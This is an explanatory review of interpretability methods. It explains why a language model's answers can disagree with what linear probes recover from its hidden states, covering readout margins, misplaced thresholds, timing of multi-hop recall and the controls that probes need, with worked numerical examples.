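# Why behavioural tests of reasoning can disagree with a neural network's internal representations

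## Behavioural tests, hidden states and probes

Researchers judge whether a neural network can reason mainly from the answers it gives and the numbers it computes on the way to them. These two kinds of evidence sometimes disagree. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, although half of the conclusions were invalid. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one about 96% of the time.

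### From a question to an answer

Suppose a language model's training text says in one place that Ann's mother is Ruth and in another that Ruth works for a firm called Harlow, but no sentence links Ann to Harlow. The obvious way to answer "Who employs Ann's mother?" then has two steps, from Ann to Ruth and from Ruth to Harlow. Ruth, whom the question doesn't name, is the intermediate result.

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to each token's list and passes on the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the list at any layer as the starting list plus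 everything the layers so far have added to it.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention carries information from one position to another, so it could bring "Ann" to the place where the model is processing "mother". The feed-forward part works on each position separately and often retrieves facts, so it could supply "Ruth". The list of numbers at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. It is "hidden" because it is neither input nor output, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print it. No number in the list is labelled "Ruth", and a single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for information in directions, that is, in weighted sums of many numbers.

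The readout follows the last layer. In a language model, it is a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry in that token's row by the matching entry in the last hidden state and adds up the products. Suppose Harlow gets a logit of 3.1 and a rival firm, Dunn, gets 2.4. If they are the only candidates, the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities of about 67% and 33%. The model then either outputs the token with the highest probability or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

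With two candidates and the first of these rules, only the difference between the logits matters. This difference is the margin. Here it is +0.7 and the model answers Harlow; at −0.1 it would answer Dunn. In symbols the margin is m = u · h, where h is the last hidden state and u is the Harlow row minus the Dunn row. So a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers shrinks to one number, and then to the sign of that number. (A model that is free to write what it likes can also name neither firm, which no margin will show.)

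### What a behavioural test measures

A behavioural test measures only the output of this process. The tester writes a finite set of questions with known answers, runs the model on them and counts the matches. This takes little effort and needs no access to the internals. The score describes the model's answers to those questions, in that format and under that scoring rule, and changing the format can change the score substantially. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experiment by Hu and Frank, who tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked the models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, even though both methods tested the same grammar.

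High scores are also open to doubt, because two models can give identical answers but compute them in different ways. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of BERT, an older language model that relied on a crude rule in tests of inference. It treated a conclusion as following from a premise if the premise contained all the conclusion's words. A model could get Ann's question right by a similarly crude rule if most people in her town happened to work for Harlow.

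Barez and colleagues hold that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. This is right if "capability" means giving correct answers. If it means working out the answer by way of Ruth, a correct answer does not confirm that the capability is present either.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. The network itself stays as it is; only the probe learns. For Ann's question, a researcher might choose the property "the mother works for Harlow", pick a layer and a position, collect the hidden states from several hundred questions of the same form about other people, and label each with the true answer. A linear probe then computes

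p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the Harlow questions and low for the rest, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer instead of finding it in the hidden state. But a linear probe can fail either because the information is missing or because the network stores it in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

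Researchers have to score a probe on questions that it did not train on. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the simplest arrangement, training on 80% of the data and scoring on the remaining 20%. A random split is not always enough, however. If Ann and Tom are siblings with the same mother, a probe that trained on the question about Tom's mother has an unfair advantage on the question about Ann's. Both questions belong on the same side of the split. Villuri and colleagues took this precaution with logical structures. They trained each probe on 29 structures and scored it on the thirtieth, repeating the procedure until they had held out every structure once. Information is accessible if a probe can recover it from such held-out items.

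Plain accuracy is a misleading measure of a probe when one outcome is rare. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took hidden states from runs in which a model wrote out its reasoning, copied them into runs in which it had to answer at once, and trained probes to predict which copies would produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the copies did on average. A probe that always predicted failure would therefore have been right about 83% of the time without detecting anything in the hidden states.

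The usual remedy is a score called AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions whose answer is Harlow, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two whose answer is another firm. There are four ways to pair a Harlow question with one of the others, and the Harlow question scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would classify only two of the four questions correctly. AUC depends on the ordering and not on the cut-off, which will matter a great deal for models whose answers all fall on one side of it. Even a high AUC needs controls, because a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property.

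Probing also requires the hidden states, which companies usually do not provide when they offer a model only through an interface. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small networks and models whose parameters anyone can download.

### Training time and the time inside one forward pass

Training changes a network's parameters in many small updates. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during training. Researchers can follow how a network develops by testing a series of checkpoints on the same questions and fitting a new probe to each checkpoint. A network's behavioural arrival on an item, or a set of items, is the point in training when it first answers correctly by some stated criterion. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a small network on chains of relations much like Ann's question and set the criterion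 at more than 95% correct on questions kept out of training.

A forward pass is the single sweep through the layers that turns an input into logits. The order in which facts appear during this sweep can differ from the order in which the network learned them. Suppose a probe finds Ruth from layer 5 onwards and Harlow only from layer 12. The network may still have learned where Ruth works before it learned who Ann's mother is. Similarly, a change that first appears at a late checkpoint may be in the network's first few layers.

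Lam-Muir warns against confusing the course of training with the course of a single calculation. This mistake would be especially easy to make with Lam-Muir's own network, which sends its state through the same four layers repeatedly within one forward pass. For example, "the answer appears after several rounds" could refer to rounds of training or to repeated passes through those layers.

### Four questions about a capability

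With these measurements in hand, "can the network do it?" breaks up into narrower questions.

| Question | How researchers find out | In Ann's case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information expressed? | They read the network's own answer | The model answers "Harlow" |
| Is it accessible? | They train a probe and score it on left-out items | A probe recovers "Ruth" or "Harlow" from a hidden state |
| Is it used? | They change the hidden state and watch the answer | Putting another mother, Vera, in Ruth's place switches the answer to Vera's employer |
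| When in training did each of these change? | They repeat the measurements at successive checkpoints | "Harlow" becomes accessible at one checkpoint, and the answer turns correct at a later one |

Villuri and colleagues describe what a model "knows", while the table uses the word "accessible". "Accessible" is more modest and fits the measurement better, because a probe's success shows what an outside classifier can do with a hidden state, but not what the network does with it.

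A model can contain accessible information that it doesn't express in its answers, as with the model that answered YES to everything. In Ann's case, this would mean that a probe trained on other families recovered Harlow while the model answered Dunn.

In the opposite case, the model answers correctly but may not represent the intermediate step. If it answers directly from its last hidden state, the answer itself must be linearly accessible there, because the readout is linear and a probe could copy its weights. But if the model arrived at Harlow because most people in Ann's town work there, there may be no trace of Ruth at any layer, even though the answer is correct.

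A probe might also be able to read Ruth's name from the hidden states even though the model doesn't use it to answer. The words "Ann's mother" could activate the name while the model reached Harlow by the shortcut, in which case swapping Ruth for Vera would not change the answer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a similar case. Probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model, but the separation came entirely from differences in task format. When the researchers intervened on the model, they found no functional link between that separation and the model's reasoning.

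A network can use information and still answer incorrectly. Suppose it finds Ruth but has stored the wrong employer for her. Replacing Ruth with Vera would change the answer, so the calculation does depend on the mother, but a behavioural test would record only a failure. The network could also use Ruth in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Interventions can also miss information that the network uses. Barez and colleagues point out that if an answer stays the same after some information is removed, this does not prove that the information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another path.

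These changes can also happen at different times in training. A model might answer Harlow by the shortcut early on and only later build a route through Ruth. Its score on the question would stay the same, while its dependence on Ruth would go from none to decisive. Or Harlow might become accessible long before the model starts giving it as the answer. A researcher asked when such a network learned to answer the two-step question would first have to say which of these changes "learned" refers to.

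### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native speaker of English who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and stresses that a system can behave well without the competence, or have the competence but fail because some constraint keeps it from showing it. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. However, if any failure can be blamed on performance, no test result can count against a claim of competence.

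The objection succeeds against anyone who blames a failure on "performance" without saying what got in the way. It is weaker once someone identifies the obstacle and removes it. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because an ape's vocal tract might be unfit for speech. Nim still did not acquire the syntax, and his failure then counted as evidence about chimpanzees. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states the corresponding rule for language models, that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. The rule needs a strict standard for "equally good". The explanation that the format got in the way meets this standard by predicting that another format will help, and it no longer does so if none helps.

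Some researchers would instead define competence and performance by measurements. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes to locate a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance in its answers to prompts. This makes claims of competence testable, but it leaves out any information in a hidden state that does not affect those probabilities. Millière and Rathkopf regard looking inside the model as the most direct way to check whether an obstacle caused a failure, but they add that researchers can sometimes decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does. If a probe finds Harlow in the hidden states behind a wrong answer, this therefore gives some support to the claim that an obstacle caused the failure, but it does not identify the obstacle.

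## How correct information inside a network can fail to reach its answer

When a probe recovers the right answer from a network that gives the wrong one, the failure could lie at several points. If the network is choosing between two answers, the last step, from the final hidden state to the answer, is simple enough to analyse exactly. This analysis distinguishes failures that need different repairs. Other failures happen before this step or in the text the model writes afterwards.

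### From hidden state to margin to answer

For a choice between YES and NO, the margin is m = u · h, where u is the readout's row for YES minus its row for NO, and h is taken after the final rescaling that most transformers apply. If the model can answer only YES or NO and always picks the higher logit, its answer A is YES when m is positive and NO when m is negative, so h determines A through m.

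It follows that A cannot carry more information than m does about, say, whether a conclusion is valid. Call the correct verdict V. Anyone who predicts V from A must follow some rule, such as "after a YES, bet on valid at four to one". Someone who has m can look at its sign, work out A and follow the same rule, so the best prediction from m is at least as good as the best prediction from A. The argument also works one step back, since anyone who has h can compute m. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. They often write it with the conditional entropy H, which is the average uncertainty about V, in bits, that remains once one has seen something else:

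H(V | h) ≤ H(V | m) ≤ H(V | A)

Both steps can discard information. If two hidden states differ only by a vector d at right angles to u, then u · d = 0 and their margins are equal, however large d is. The answer then depends only on the margin's sign, so a margin of 0.01 produces the same YES as a margin of 10. The answers are reliable only if valid and invalid items differ along u and zero lies between their margins.

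Villuri and colleagues use this to classify the ways a model's answers can end up at chance. They tell these apart by also measuring how well the margin ranks the items and how well a probe does.

| Failure | AUC of the margin | AUC of a probe | Predicted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Changing one number, or changing the prompt so that the margins move |
| Misaligned readout | About 0.5 | High | Only methods with access to the hidden states |
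| Absent information | Low | Low | None |

### A misplaced threshold

Suppose that half of a large set of conclusions are valid. The margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 5.6 for valid conclusions and 3.6 for invalid ones. The model answers NO to an invalid conclusion only if its margin falls more than 3.6 standard deviations below the mean, which happens about once in 6,300 cases. It practically never answers NO to a valid one. The model therefore answers YES almost always and is right 50% of the time.

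If the model instead answers YES only when m exceeds 4.6, it gets about 84% of each group right, because this threshold is one standard deviation below the valid mean and one above the invalid mean. The AUC is about 0.92 with either threshold, because a random valid margin minus a random invalid one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive about 92% of the time.

The same example illustrates the inequality. The margin carries about 0.49 bits of information about V, out of a possible 1 bit. The answer carries about 0.37 bits with the threshold at 4.6 and less than 0.0001 bits with the threshold at zero. Even a well-placed threshold loses some information, because the answer does not show how far the margin was from the threshold.

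The distance between the middle of the margins and the point where the answer switches is the threshold offset, here 4.6. (Villuri and colleagues measured an offset of similar size in the model that answered YES 1,200 times.) Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, offer a partial explanation of where such offsets come from. They split each hidden state into the average over all items, h̄, and the item's own deviation from it, which splits the margin too:

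m = u · h̄ + u · (h − h̄)

The first term is a baseline shared by every item. It is 4.6 in the example, where the second term averages +1 for valid items and −1 for invalid ones. Ruscio and Thompson link the baseline to word frequency. If the readout rows of common tokens share a direction, and the average hidden state points partly along it, common tokens start with a lead that the evidence about the particular item has to overcome. Frequency is probably not the whole cause, because when Ruscio and Thompson removed the frequency direction from the hidden state on factual questions, the model's choices shifted but rarely became correct.

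If the threshold is the problem, a researcher may be able to fix it without knowing any correct answers. In the example, if half the items are valid, the median of all the margins is 4.6, exactly where the threshold should go. But this method depends on knowing the proportion of valid items. If 80% are valid and the researcher still puts the threshold at the median, which is now about 5.3, accuracy is about 68%, worse than the 80% the model would get by answering YES to everything.

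With more than two options, each option needs its own correction. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, give an example from a language model that had to choose between "true", "false" and "unknown", where the right answer was "true" (figures rounded):

| | "unknown" | "true" | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before correction | −3.5 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Amount added | 0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
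| Score after correction | −3.5 | −2.6 | −4.6 |

Adding the same amount to all three options' scores would not change the answer, so correcting two of them is enough. Yan and colleagues chose the two corrections that made the model's answers to a separate set of unlabelled questions match assumed proportions of the three labels, then applied them unchanged to new questions. As few as 25 unlabelled questions were enough for several models. Adding fixed amounts to the scores cannot give a model the ability to reason, so a large gain in accuracy means that the scores already differed between questions with different correct answers. Some models did not gain. On a set of logic questions, the accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open model, went from 34.3% to 33.5%, about what guessing would give. All of the test sets were balanced between the labels, so the results are little guide to how well the method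 works when the proportions are unknown.

### Information that the readout misses

For a misaligned readout, take a hidden state with only two coordinates and let u = (1, 0), so that the margin is just the first coordinate. Four items then look like this:

| Item | Hidden state h | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | (0.7, 1) | 0.7 | YES |
| Valid | (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 | NO |
| Invalid | (0.7, −1) | 0.7 | YES |
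| Invalid | (−0.2, −1) | −0.2 | NO |

The second coordinate separates the classes perfectly, so a probe with weights (0, 1) gets every item right. But the margins of the two classes are identical, so their AUC is 0.5 and the model scores 50% at any threshold. Someone who saw only the logits for YES and NO could not tell the classes apart.

A repair has to change the readout or the hidden state. For example, one could add twice the second coordinate to the first before the readout. The margins of the four items, from top to bottom, would become 2.7, 1.8, −1.3 and −2.2, and every answer would be right. This repair is easy because the relevant direction is known in this example, but in a real network someone has to find it first, usually with labelled examples.

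Most real cases should fall between these two extremes. Suppose the class means lie 2 standard deviations apart along the best direction, with equal noise in all directions. If u is at 60 degrees to that direction, the separation along u is 2 × cos 60° = 1 standard deviation, and the AUC drops from about 0.92 to 0.76. A threshold offset can then make the answers even less accurate.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured such a mixture in models that had to choose which of four emotions a recorded voice expressed. Four options give three independent differences between logits. Any part of the hidden state orthogonal to all three corresponding differences between readout rows has no direct effect on which option scores highest. Peng and Nuchged compared the accuracy of the model's actual reply,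 its highest-scoring option, the best linear rule they could fit to the three logit differences, and a linear probe on the full hidden state. The differences between successive accuracies in this list add up exactly to the gap between the reply and the probe.

In the model Phi-4-MM, accuracy on one set of recordings was 27.9% for the replies, 35.4% for the rule fitted to the logits and 72.2% for the probe. Better use of the logits could therefore close only 7.5 points of the 44.3-point gap between the replies and the probe. The probe had far more inputs than the fitted rule, which may explain part of the remaining gap, so Peng and Nuchged treat that gap as a difference in performance and not as a direct measure of hidden information. In separate comparisons that gave both methods the same number of dimensions, they still found information about emotion that the readout could not pick up.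 Replacing this information with that from a recording of a different emotion usually had little effect on the model's answer, so a probe could access it but the model apparently made little use of it.

Information at right angles to the readout has no effect on the answer if it is in the last hidden state. In an earlier layer, such information can still affect the answer, because the remaining layers may move it into a direction that the readout uses.

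### What "nothing to recover" can mean

If conditional entropy is used to define when information is absent, no information about the prompt is ever absent from a standard transformer's last hidden state, h. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different last hidden states in these models. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that shared one. In a logic test, the prompt determines whether the conclusion is valid (V), so an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the prompt from h and work out the answer. H(V | h) is therefore zero even for a model with no ability in logic.

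A more useful definition of information accounts for what the observer can compute. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compare an encrypted message with the same message in plain text. Each determines the other, so both contain the same information in the classical sense, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. They therefore define usable information relative to a family of permitted predictors. For a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, information is "absent" when no weighted sum predicts it better than guessing.

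Usable information, unlike the classical kind, can increase through computation, as it does when someone decrypts the message. One might worry that this undoes the argument about h, m and A, but for linear classifiers and accuracy a version of it survives. The rule "YES if m exceeds t" is itself a linear classifier of h, with u as its weights, and the model's own rule is the special case t = 0. So the best linear classifier of h is at least as accurate as the best threshold on m, which in turn is at least as accurate as the model. (A probe that researchers fit to limited data may fall short of the best one.)

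No such ordering holds between layers. A verdict may be inaccessible in layer 3, accessible in layer 18 and harder to access again in the last layer. If a probe on a middle layer does better than the margin, the readout may be at fault, or the later layers may have failed to keep the information in a linear form. Villuri and colleagues' main probe on their smallest model read a middle layer, so either explanation could account for its lead over the margin.

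The prediction that absent information cannot be recovered holds only for methods that reread the same hidden states. A model that writes out intermediate steps performs more computation, which can give it access to a verdict that was inaccessible when it had to answer immediately.

### Probes that succeed on wrong answers

Many studies test a probe on the questions that the model gets wrong. If the probe still recovers the right answer, it is tempting to conclude that the readout lost the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why this does not follow. Let Z be the correct label, R the last hidden state, S the list of logits for the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. Since R determines S and S determines Ẑ,

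H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The information about Z lost between the hidden state R and the logits S is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R). Comparing a probe on R with the model's answer Ẑ covers both this step and the step from the logits to the answer.

In their counterexample, a probe on R is right on every error even though the logits have lost no information about the label. Let the label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let R = Z, and let the logits for classes 0 and 1 be S = (0, Z − 2). The logits are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The network answers 0 in both cases, so its answer gives no information about Z and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. But the second logit alone determines the label, so H(Z | S) = H(Z | R) = 0. The errors come from a misplaced threshold, as in the earlier example but without noise, and a cutoff of −1.5 on the second logit would make every answer correct.

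All the errors in the example have the label 1, so a "probe" that ignored the hidden state and always output 1 would also be right on every one of them. More generally, if there are only two possible answers, knowing that one is wrong is enough to identify the right one. A probe's success on errors alone therefore means little unless there are more than two possible answers or the researchers also report its performance on the items the network answered correctly.

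*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) used about 50 candidate answers, which removes this second problem. Its prompts assigned words to keys, such as "apple" to one and "banana" to another, added filler text and then asked for the first word. When the model Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The paper expresses such gaps as the ratio of "used" information (what can be inferred about the truth from the answer) to "available" information (what can be inferred from the hidden state). A low ratio shows that the answer expresses less than the hidden state contains, but it doesn't show that the network failed to route the information to its logits. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample, the ratio is zero even though the logits contain all the information.

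A fairer test is to train one decoder on the hidden states and another on the logits for the same items, then score both on new items. If the hidden-state decoder were reliably more accurate, that would suggest the readout lost information. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on a late checkpoint of a small language model and detected no such advantage on the items the model got wrong. But they had only 20 training examples per class, so they could have missed a real difference.

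### Information that does not get to the answer position in time

The model answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Information that is accessible at an earlier word may never reach that state in a usable form.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that even simple recall depends on information moving to the final position in the prompt. Agarwal used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and records whether the answer changes. For example, he replaced the state at "France" in "The capital of France is" with the state at "Japan" from a second prompt. In early layers, this kind of replacement changed the answer to the other country's capital 90–100% of the time, while replacing the state at the final position did so only about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed. Information about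 the country was thus present from the start, but it controlled the answer only after it reached the final position. The experiments covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and used fill-in-the-blank prompts that need a single step.

A model has less room for delay when a question has two steps. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. In cases where the model could answer each step separately but failed on the combination, they could still decode the intermediate name from its internal representation at the end of "the performer of Imagine" 41–78% of the time, depending on the model.

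Their explanation is that Lennon's name sometimes appears too late in the network, when the layers that could supply his spouse may have already run. In the question about Ann's mother, Ruth's name would appear after the layers that could have supplied her employer. Biran and colleagues tested this idea by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the computation continue. In the best case, this produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers in 66% of the failures. Since they counted a success if any pair worked, the figure shows what is possible with ideal choices of layers, not what a practical method would achieve.

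Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the timing more directly by inserting the representation of the intermediate entity at different layers of an unmodified model. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting it between layers 2 and 10 helped with the second step, but inserting it in late layers did not. He also found a failure that timing alone does not explain. After additional training on an altered fact, such as a person's new citizenship, models stated the fact correctly at least 97% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of two-step questions that depended on it. In the layers that mattered, the representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" was still closer to the old country in most cases. When Shi replaced it with the model's normal representation of the new country, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about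 55%.

Changing the final threshold will not fix failures like these. If the model never gets from Ruth to Harlow, the last hidden state may contain no accessible information about Harlow, even though a probe can easily detect Ruth at an earlier position.

### The right option under the wrong letter

A multiple-choice question adds a step, since the model has to find the right option and then produce its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs that two language models do these one after the other. They trained probes to identify the winning option from hidden states at different points in the prompt, then shuffled the letters without reordering the options. A probe on the line break after the last option still identified the winning option's position but could no longer predict its letter. Close to the point where the model answers, the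 probes predicted the letter but no longer identified the position.

A model could therefore pick the right option and attach the wrong letter to it. Villuri and colleagues found what looks like an extreme case when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. For one order of the options, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03. The margin was still highly informative, since reversing its sign would give an AUC of 0.97. But moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, because changing a threshold doesn't reverse the ranking. One also can't tell from the model's scores alone that the sign needs reversing.

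### Replies that contain no valid answer

A model that is free to write anything may give its highest logit to a third token, which the margin does not include. Villuri and colleagues' largest model, for example, gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 replies. Karim and colleagues measure this failure separately, by taking the highest logit among the candidates and subtracting the highest logit among all other tokens. If the result is negative, the model is about to write something that is not a candidate.

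Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that scoring only the permitted answers can hide the fact that a model is answering a different question. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was one of the letters A to D, which means it was starting to answer the quoted question. The five numbers together typically had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but a program that compares only those numbers still returns a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.49. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

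They recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers, which requires no labels. A low total is a reason to doubt the scores, but they can still be useful. In another test, the combined probability of "True" and "False" was typically below one in ten million, yet comparing their probabilities still tended to rank the model's correct answers above its incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.66 on one set of questions and 0.86 on another.

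*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an evaluation on Korean questions in which software searched the model's written replies for an answer and counted a reply as wrong if it found none. A manual check of 160 such replies found that the software had missed a valid answer in only 2. The others offered irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or gave no answer. However, the zero scores for these replies do not show which option the model's logits favoured.

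A multi-token answer can also be wrong even when its first token is correct. When Ruscio and Thompson edited the last hidden state so that the correct first token ranked highest, most of the full answers were still wrong. In a related result from Yan and colleagues, one model's logits for the label alone identified the right answer 62.7% of the time, but its scores for the complete answer string did so only 37.4% of the time.

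## What a probe shows and the controls it needs

Suppose a probe on the hidden states for Ann's question and others like it predicts the right employer 90% of the time. The network may have worked out the answers. But it may instead be that Harlow employs 90% of the mothers in the data, that the probe picked up a word that often appears with Harlow, or that the probe learned where each mother works from its own training labels. Even if the network did work out the answers, it might not use them afterwards. Each possibility needs a different control.

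### Class frequencies, shuffled labels and leaks

The simplest control is to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on the language model BERT to recognise properties of words. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right 93.5% of the time, and their probe for parts of speech 92.3%. But the most common named-entity label covered 86.1% of the words, while the most common part of speech covered only 31.8%. The part-of-speech probe therefore beat the rule by 60.5 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the named-entity probe.

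Another control randomly shuffles the training labels among the hidden states and retrains the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 language models, with three possible labels. Average accuracy was 33.2%, about chance, compared with 69–91% for the true labels. This rules out some faults in the procedure, such as a scoring program that gives undeserved credit, but little else. Shuffling breaks the link between items and labels, so no probe can predict the labels of new items better than chance, whatever cues it would otherwise exploit. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe sorted descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.6% for shuffled labels. The control did not reveal that a classifier could reach 54.6% from word frequencies alone.

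The way researchers split the data can also distort the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of near-identical items with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, well below chance, presumably because the probe gave each test item the label of its near-copy. Keeping both members of a pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%.

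More often, a leak between training and test data inflates the probe's score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes on some positions in a long sequence and tested them on the positions in between. For one slowly changing sequence, the probe explained 88% of the variation in the target, but only 74% when tested on a different sequence. The median over 240 combinations of model and sequence type fell only from 98.6% to 97.6%, so a high median doesn't rule out a serious leak in particular cases.

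A more demanding test leaves whole kinds of item out of the training data, as Villuri and colleagues did with logical structures. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained a probe to detect four types of error and tested it on a fifth. A probe that had learned only the surface features of each type should fail this test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes such a failure. Its probes appeared to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, but when the researchers varied format separately from purpose, the probes turned out to be detecting format.

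### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Suppose the hidden state contains Ruth's name but nothing about her employer. If Ruth appears in several questions, a probe can learn from its labels that "Ruth" goes with "Harlow", and then predict an employer that the network never stored.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes memorise labels. In the real task, a probe identified each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "ran" had the same label wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Unlike shuffled labels, they can be learned, because the same words appear again in the test. Hewitt and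 Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Its score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score.

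*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it has only one label in the control task, where memorisation is the best strategy. The objection is fair. Selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, not how it got its real score. Keeping all questions about the same mother on one side of the train-test split deals with memorisation more directly.

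But this precaution doesn't help if the probe learns a general rule, because a rule also works on new items. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had to account for this possibility in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, sums such as 327 + 471 and took its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. The model got only 1.04% of about 320,000 sums wrong, nearly always in the hundreds digit. So they selected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained probes to predict the true hundreds digit. In the last layers, several kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time, whereas a probe that copied the model's answer would have been right about half the time.

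A probe that predicts the right sum may be adding the two numbers itself rather than reading a sum the model has represented. Sun and colleagues reasoned that a probe able to add would succeed wherever the two numbers were available. At layer 5, other probes recovered the individual digits of the two numbers with accuracies from 88% to 100%, yet the probes for the sum did well only in much deeper layers. This suggests that the sum probes were not simply adding. Sun and colleagues find it more plausible that these probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer than that the hidden state contains a clean representation of it.

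That caution seems right, because later layers might arrange the two numbers so that a probe can learn to add them more easily, even if the model has not finished the sum. A useful further control would be to train the same probe on the digits alone, with the same 560 training examples. If this control probe failed, the original probe would be less likely to be doing all the addition itself.

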